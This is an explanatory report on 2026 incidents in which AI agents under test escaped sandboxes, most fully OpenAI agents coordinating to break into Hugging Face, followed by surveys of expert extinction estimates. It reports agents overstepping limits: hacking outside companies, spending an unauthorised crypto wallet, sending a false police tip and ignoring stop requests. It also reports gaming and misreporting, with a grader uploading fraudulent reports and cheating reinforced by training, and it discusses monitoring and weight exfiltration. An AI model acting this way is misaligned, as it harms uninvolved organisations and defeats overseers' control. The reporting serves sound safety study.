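Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents, more than half, took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most were not involved.

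METR also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had said in July that its models were after the test solutions, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. They inferred from the published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

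The investigators looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's computers or the company's response. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except in cases it marks. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* reports that David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, complained that the investigators got only limited access. METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming.

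### What OpenAI disclosed and what it paused

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised more details. Three days later it had still given no date for them, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem at about the same time, compared with OpenAI's seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026).

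The full technical report followed on 26 August. OpenAI admitted that it should have reacted to earlier signs and called the incident a "warning shot". By then it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reports significant cost and delay to its research.

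OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, during all training and testing that involves tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity.

### Breaches at other companies

Meta, Google and Anthropic traced their cases to misconfigured test environments that had left their models connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. All three had run security exercises with Irregular, an independent testing firm. In May a Gemini model used public information and guessed credentials to enter the systems of three companies. A Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service and made changes to that company's internal systems. Meta says this was not a sandbox escape, which is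 fair because the model already had internet access, but it still attacked a company that had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic first disclosed breaches at three organisations. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security scanner, which exposed credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's infrastructure.

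In a fourth disclosed case, an early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists another case from July, in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide.

In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. That is about 8 per cent, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 per cent. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that one agent faked identities to plant malware. The institute spotted unusual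 data traffic and contained the breach within about an hour, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Summer of Rogue AI*.

### OpenAI's other cases, and reports from October and November

The Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before OpenAI admitted involvement, it had described a different model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 5 August OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests, including one in which a model broke into a real website.

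Other agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI did not tell the public about the incident. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) credits Reuters with the story, and *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then promised rules for disclosing such cases. By late September, it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

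In June an OpenAI agent accessed non-public data on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a forensic inquiry into whether other government systems were affected, and OpenAI apologised.

In October OpenAI added four cases from June to its public list, bringing the total to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the government, so this may be the same as the Australian case. In another, a model that was looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. A third model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had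 not given it and used the money to buy something, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

In the most recent case on the list, from 6 October, an automated grader (an AI model that marks other models' work) tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. On 18 November OpenAI described another agent, which had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

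India's cyber-security agency said on 15 October that AI companies had told it that agents under test had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. None of the victims had noticed, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026).

Five days later, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath mathematics test. The research company Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, to see how they would handle an impossible task, and had told them never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that when the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and returned to the real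 one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

The table groups the cases by how far the agents got through five stages of escape. Agents at stage 1 only exceeded their instructions, while those at stage 2 reached outside systems. Stage 3 would involve copying the weights out.

| Case | What the agents did | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Ran commands on a company's servers and took credentials | 2 |
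| OpenAI, GitHub | Left a sandbox and posted publicly | 2 |
| OpenAI, two cases disclosed on 5 August | Escaped tests; one broke into a website | 2 |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Left about 17,000 posts | 2 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Accessed non-public data | 2 |
| OpenAI, hospital data | Got past a government site's access controls | 2 |
| OpenAI, public data search | Changed an organisation's internal systems | 2 |
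| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | Spent money without permission | 2 |
| OpenAI, automated grader | Tried to upload fraudulent reports | 1 |
| OpenAI, email scripts | Wrote the scripts but did not run them | 1 |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Entered live systems; one agent spread malicious software | 2 |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Read a user's personal information | 2 |
| Anthropic, police tip | Sent a false report to the police | 2 |
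| UK AI Security Institute | Took 19 unauthorised actions online | 2 |
| Meta | Changed a company's internal systems | 2 |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | 2 |
| Indian organisations, developers unnamed | Read confidential records | 2 |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | Probed a live website for confidential data | 2 |

### No sign of copied weights

None of these reports shows an agent copying its weights out or a model sustaining itself on machines outside its developer's control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) states that in the July attack the agents reached the internet, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and someone could have shut them down as a last resort. Engineers have so far limited the damage from incidents by switching the models off, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë*.

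Hugging Face said that the attacker kept moving its control system between public services, but this system was only the set of tools for sending orders to the hijacked machines. The orders still came from models at OpenAI, so OpenAI stopped the attacker when it stopped the test runs. In its account of the shutdown, OpenAI does not mention any attempt by the agents to prevent it.

The takeover of OpenAI's research computers was more worrying than anything that happened at Hugging Face, because an agent in control of those computers would not need to copy its weights elsewhere. METR did not examine this part of the incident, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how the takeover ended.

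Companies could also have missed something, since OpenAI found most of its cases late. They are less likely to miss a theft of weights than a stolen password, because the weights file is so large. But the evidence against such a theft is that companies with imperfect monitoring haven't reported one, which doesn't prove that none happened.

### The quarrel over the word "rogue"

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, as did Sherman (2026) in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not contain the word.

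Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks "rogue" is the wrong word for OpenAI's agent. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view, it simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals. He also disputes that the agent did as it was told, because breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

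The agents' written reasoning supports Hobbhahn. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued for the sake of the goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. Several refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". These disagreements would not have arisen in a system that was only following an instruction to its logical conclusion. The messages don't show a revolt either, since the agents' common aim was a higher test score.

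Other objections to the word "rogue" concern its effect on readers. The journalist Karl Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, argues that talk of AI "gone rogue" suggests a sentient machine and helps executives avoid responsibility for what their companies do. He has a point about the grammar, at least, since "the agents went rogue" doesn't mention the team that saw the warning signs in May.

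### Was it carelessness?

Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test seemed poorly isolated and poorly monitored. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, thought OpenAI should have cut it off from other networks completely. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the story of machines going rogue distracted from the real problem.

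If carelessness explains these incidents, they should have occurred mostly where safeguards were missing, and ordinary precautions should prevent most of them. OpenAI's later tests support this. When it gave the models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. The monitoring OpenAI has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The errors with Irregular's tests also fit this explanation, as does the Epoch case, in which people set the agents an impossible task and forbade them to quit.

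A bad network setting explains how a model got onto the internet, but not why it then guessed passwords or published malicious software. OpenAI's test environment had no such opening, and the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get out. Part of the cause was training that rewarded cheating, as the Breakthrough Journal article argued. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had reinforced them.

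This can be called human error, since people designed those rewards, but the error is then a badly specified goal, which is where the takeover argument begins. Better network settings would have contained the results in July, but the goal would still have been badly specified.

People who fear a loss of control also reply that careless operators are part of the risk. The companies had skilled security staff and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, yet failures still occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a government institute whose job is to test dangerous models. A safety argument that depends on operators making no mistakes is therefore weak. Still, the failures do not show that such mistakes will grow into an existential disaster, and correcting one procedure may protect the three companies that shared a contractor.

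### Was it publicity?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in an interview for Hindustan Times' *Primarily a PR story*. He does not deny that the break-in happened, but he thinks OpenAI was continuing a campaign it began with GPT-2 in 2019, in which warning of danger is also a way to tell investors that the product is powerful. His view has some support in OpenAI's first statement, in which the company referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to the models.

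The year's events are difficult to explain as marketing by OpenAI. Hugging Face told the story first, without knowing that OpenAI was involved. Brockman avoided questions, and outsiders had to uncover the incident on the German wiki. OpenAI also delayed research, apologised to Australia and sent letters to more than 100 organisations. Thickstun made his remarks before most of this was known, and they are more useful as a comment on the wording of one press statement than as an explanation of what happened that year.

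He expects computer systems to become safer if attackers and defenders have comparable models, because AI makes expert security work cheap. For example, Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The Indian organisations noticed nothing. Defenders may gain as much from AI as attackers do in the long run, but in 2026 many did not yet have the tools in place.

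### Was it a warning?

Hobbhahn said that OpenAI was lucky the agents hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack exposed a large blind spot in AI policy. Stuart Russell referred to "significant loss of control events" and pointed out that the agents also took over much of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

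This reading has the best record of prediction. METR began collecting cases before the summer, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In its spring report, METR had also judged small rogue deployments inside AI companies plausible. David Rein estimated that Anthropic would need days, or at most weeks, to catch one. That fits what happened at OpenAI, which caught its case 11 days after the July message board was created.

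There is weaker evidence that the problem is getting worse. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, before the company tightened its controls, although steady disclosures through the autumn gave the impression that incidents were increasing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, against a previous peak of 10.5 in March. That is an increase of less than 8 per cent, while journalists and companies were looking for such incidents harder than ever.

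Seeing the breakouts as a warning also does not by itself explain why the agents achieved so little. They pooled their work and did things that none could have done alone, but they also blocked one another's programs, ignored requests to stop and spent days attacking a company to satisfy a check that did not exist. Better judgement might have made them more dangerous by leading them to hide their tracks, or less dangerous by leading them to realise that they could simply submit the flag.

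People have also begun to suspect rogue AI in ordinary failures. When outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary findings, including a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank, and nobody has produced evidence that AI was involved.

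Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a more capable swarm of the same kind could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a botnet could outlast an ordinary shutdown only if the model's weights had left the company, if the malicious software no longer needed the model, or if the company failed to notice what its own computers were doing, as happened for several days in July.

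## What experts estimate, and how far their numbers can be trusted

OpenAI stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew about them, but nobody can yet observe whether people could stop a far more capable system. Estimates of the danger therefore depend on expert judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at 0 per cent, Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 per cent, and Yudkowsky at almost 100 per cent. Surveys give a better idea of how common each view is.

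### Surveys that ask for a probability

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied in October 2023. The team randomly assigned each person one of three similar questions about extinction. The most general was how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

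A minority of very high answers explains the gap between the two averages. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of these answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Journalists sometimes confuse the two averages. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, for example, gave 5 per cent as the mean, which hides how worried that minority was.

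AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them. On the general question, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

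The median doubled in a little over a year, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave a figure of 10 per cent or more. A small shift in opinion was therefore enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate the attack on Hugging Face. The survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples.

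### The figure of 3 per cent

In April 2026 a *Nature* article, "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", cited a finding that only 3 per cent of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. The figure comes from a University College London team that surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. The team wanted to know whether the public debate reflected researchers' opinions (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

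One open-ended question was "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 per cent.

She counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk. The three categories together make up at most 8.4 per cent, because an answer could fall under more than one. The existential-risk figure alone therefore understates how common fear of losing control of AI was, but that fear was still no more common than worry about misinformation.

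The results are compatible because AI Impacts asked for a probability and the London team asked for a ranking. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster some day may still worry more about fake videos, because they are already here and she knows what she would do about them. Another may put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and worry about it more than almost anything else.

The latest AI Impacts survey found both attitudes among the same group of respondents. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals, although half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance.

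A poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, found similarly mixed views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few respondents, that share could easily be nine points too high or too low. Most respondents still saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society.

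The 3 per cent figure is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it does not show that they think extinction is very unlikely, because the London survey did not include a question about its likelihood.

### Sceptics and worried experts in the same room

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics to find out why informed people disagree so much. The concerned participants were all specialists, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events in the near term.

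A group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics spent many hours on each other's arguments, with little effect. The concerned group estimated a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics estimated 0.12 per cent. The academic version is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

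The participants also looked for future findings that would change their minds, the most important being evidence that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. By late 2026, AI systems had done parts of this in staged tests, but no public report described one that had copied its own weights out of a company and kept running while people tried to remove it. Sceptics can fairly say that the condition is still unmet, though worried experts can fairly answer that the best models in early 2023 failed at almost every part of the task.

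Even a clear result might leave the two groups far apart. Suppose the result were ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who started at 0.12 per cent should then raise their estimate to about 1.2 per cent, and someone who started at 20 per cent should raise theirs to about 71 per cent. The result would have to be about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world to bring the sceptic up to 20 per cent.

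The starting points therefore matter more than almost any single discovery. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* similarly explains the disagreement in a larger contest that the institute ran in 2022. Some participants started from how rarely technologies have caused catastrophes, others from how AI differs from earlier technologies. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and testing today's models cannot show which is better.

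### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looks for another cause of the disagreement. Field surveyed AI experts, asking how familiar they were with the main ideas of AI safety. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to those ideas, and the least familiar were also the least concerned. He found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent that people can't control.

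The result gives some support to the complaint that critics reject arguments they have never read. But the influence could run the other way, since a researcher who finds the idea of a takeover absurd has little reason to learn its vocabulary. LeCun and Pinker have both answered the arguments in public and remain unconvinced. The larger AI Impacts sample suggests that thinking about the subject makes only a modest difference. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who in 2023 had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. People who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

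Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see new systems first, but they have also chosen careers based on the assumption that those systems will be extremely powerful.

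### Different events under one name

The most alarming estimates of 2026 came from people who work or have worked at AI companies. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent and gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments pass no regulation and companies do not slow down together.

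Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, which ran some of the copying and shutdown tests. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

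"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it only for extinction, while others include lesser disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about a far smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters were more pessimistic about this than experts were.

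| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Concerned group, 2023 exercise | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 exercise | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
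| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 70% (median) |

A newspaper that printed the last column alone would be comparing a bad industrial accident with the end of humanity.

Some estimates are also hard to reconcile with others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be above 85 per cent. The institute's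 panel gave only 62 per cent for an easier threshold and a period about 20 years longer. The 18 risks overlap, which lowers the combined figure, but people who rate risks one at a time probably also do not check what their answers add up to.

### Numbers without a method

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Some probabilities rest on a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as when an insurer prices a young driver's policy using records of many other young drivers. Human extinction by a machine has no past cases, and it is a matter of taste whether the nearest comparison is the arrival of a more intelligent species, the invention of electricity or the atomic bomb.

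Other probabilities come from a tested model. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if none of that size has ever hit it, because they understand how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave.

Success at predicting elections and wars does not show that a forecaster can accurately estimate the chance of much rarer events. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 0.12 per cent chance, about one should occur. Estimates ten times too high or too low could therefore go unnoticed for many years.

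People who take the danger seriously concede many of the problems with these estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom) and that estimates rely on theory and personal judgement about things that have never happened. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the probability into four components, but it gives them values that are rough guesses chosen to fit figures experts had already published, so its calculation is not an independent check on those figures.

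AI systems are no better as a source. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8. Their answers varied far less than those of human researchers. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing published opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

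Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who claim no special knowledge of AI, make a related complaint that precise-looking numbers distract people from asking how a disaster would happen. They cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study that tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everybody, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to do so. They wonder why a system that could take over so much industry unnoticed couldn't also make more warheads.

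The question is a good one, but it does not show that the danger is small. RAND may have overestimated the danger from the gas or underestimated the danger from the warheads. Still, the example shows how much an estimate can depend on an assumption that few readers will see.

In the AI Impacts document, Grace replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A minister who refuses to give a number and rejects every precaution is acting as if the number were low. Grace thinks the estimates are useful for correcting a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, but she does not claim that they are reliable.

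She is right about the minister, but a decision reveals much less than a stated probability would. A homeowner who turns down flood insurance costing £1,000 a year on a £200,000 house probably thinks the yearly chance of losing the house is below about 1 in 200, but her choice doesn't show whether she thinks it is 1 in 300 or 1 in 3 million. Similarly, people can take a risk seriously without claiming to know whether it is 2 per cent or 20.

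The unreliability of these numbers is as much a problem for confident sceptics as for confident pessimists. If no reference class or model supports a figure of 50 per cent, none supports LeCun's 0 per cent either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Used this way, the figure is not the result of a calculation.

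### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, including doubts about who responded. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part in 2023, and about 10 per cent in 2024. If people who fear extinction are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how much experts fear it.

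To reduce selection bias, AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and described the subject in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end of the survey. Only 10.3 per cent said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Respondents with little or no previous interest also gave a median of 5 per cent, which is the best evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result.

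Some bias may remain, but only severe bias would make the concern disappear. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of 10 per cent or more. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34 per cent, and if they were three times as likely, about 26 per cent.

AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4 per cent and says outsiders cannot check how the researchers chose whom to invite. AI Impacts is comparing a rival's survey with its own, but critics who distrust the AI Impacts survey because of who replied should be at least as careful with the London one. Self-selected groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a mean of 50.5 per cent on nearly the same question among the audience at a public event at Harvard, before anyone had spoken.

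The estimates' sensitivity to wording is a bigger weakness. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10 per cent when the question specified human inability to control AI. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Separate random samples answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the answers clearly depend on what a question brings to mind.

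The same thing happens with dates. The latest respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not fully understand the 56-year gap.

A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect. They first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to an ordinary request for a percentage. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that someone who meant a tiny chance would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't show how many of the lowest answers mean "almost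 never".

The survey question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations, because some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. A headline about a 5 or 10 per cent chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" therefore overstates what the respondents estimated.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and many have been too cautious. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave 2061 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task. The estimate was 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, superforecasters estimated how soon AI would reach certain test scores. According to You On AI Field Guide, a follow-up in September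 2025 found that they had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to results that AI had already achieved.

This record weakens one reason for trusting the low estimates. Superforecasters' main claim to authority is that they predict the next few years well, and a sceptic might have put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent partly because he expected slow progress. But the specialists in the contest underestimated progress too. Test scores also measure only ability, and the risk of extinction depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could still stop them, as well as on ability.

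## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics say that headlines about a 10 per cent chance of extinction leave people with less time, money and concern for the harm AI already does. Such headlines can influence people even if the figure is worthless. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a similar complaint before ChatGPT existed, warning in *Nature* in 2016 that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the systems already in use. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one specialist said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that it is not necessarily the greatest risk.

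### The argument and its four effects

Swoboda and colleagues formalise the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates and companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads to laws aimed at AI systems that do not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the real harms of today's AI.

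For each of the four effects, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They find little support for any of the four. The group is not entirely neutral, since one member works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but its questions are the right ones.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues credit ChatGPT, which attracted investors and also made more people worry about extinction. That explains the boom, but fear of extinction had already contributed to it by influencing a few founders rather than newspaper readers. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who feared superintelligence long avoided publicity in case it set off a race to build one. Bostrom's book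 then made their worries famous in 2014 and helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

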